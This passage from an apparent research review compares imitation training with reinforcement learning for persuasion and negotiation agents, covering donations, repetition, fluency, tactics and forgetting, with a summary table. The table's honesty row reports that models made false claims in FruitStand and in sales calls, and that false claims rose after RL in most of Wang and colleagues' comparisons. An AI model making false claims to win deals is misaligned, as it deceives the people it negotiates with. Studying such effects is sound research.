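The reward penalised repetition, yet people found the version without RL less repetitive and gave it more money. The filter passed slightly fewer drafts with RL, 84.4% compared with 85.3%. RL raised the ratings for consistency and persuasiveness but hardly changed fluency. Shi and colleagues tested each version statistically only against the imitation baseline, so the differences between the last two rows may be due to chance. The stronger result is that, without any RL, a few hours of expert choices significantly reduced repetition and nearly doubled donations.

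### Results by type of behaviour

The table combines these studies with the direct comparisons from earlier sections. "Imitation" here means supervised training on a fixed set of examples.

| Behaviour | Which did better | Main evidence | Direct comparison in negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Imitation in small networks, unknown in large models | People rated He and colleagues' word-level model 3.0 for human-likeness after imitation and 1.7 after RL | Small networks only |
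| Tactics | Mixed | In the study by Bergemann and colleagues, imitation led to better prices and RL usually to more deals | Yes, but RL started from the imitation model |
| Honesty | Unclear | The share of false claims in FruitStand was 39% after imitation and 32% after RL, but false claims rose after RL in five of six comparisons in Wang and colleagues' sales calls | None in price bargaining |
| Retained skills | RL | Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found much less forgetting after RL | None |
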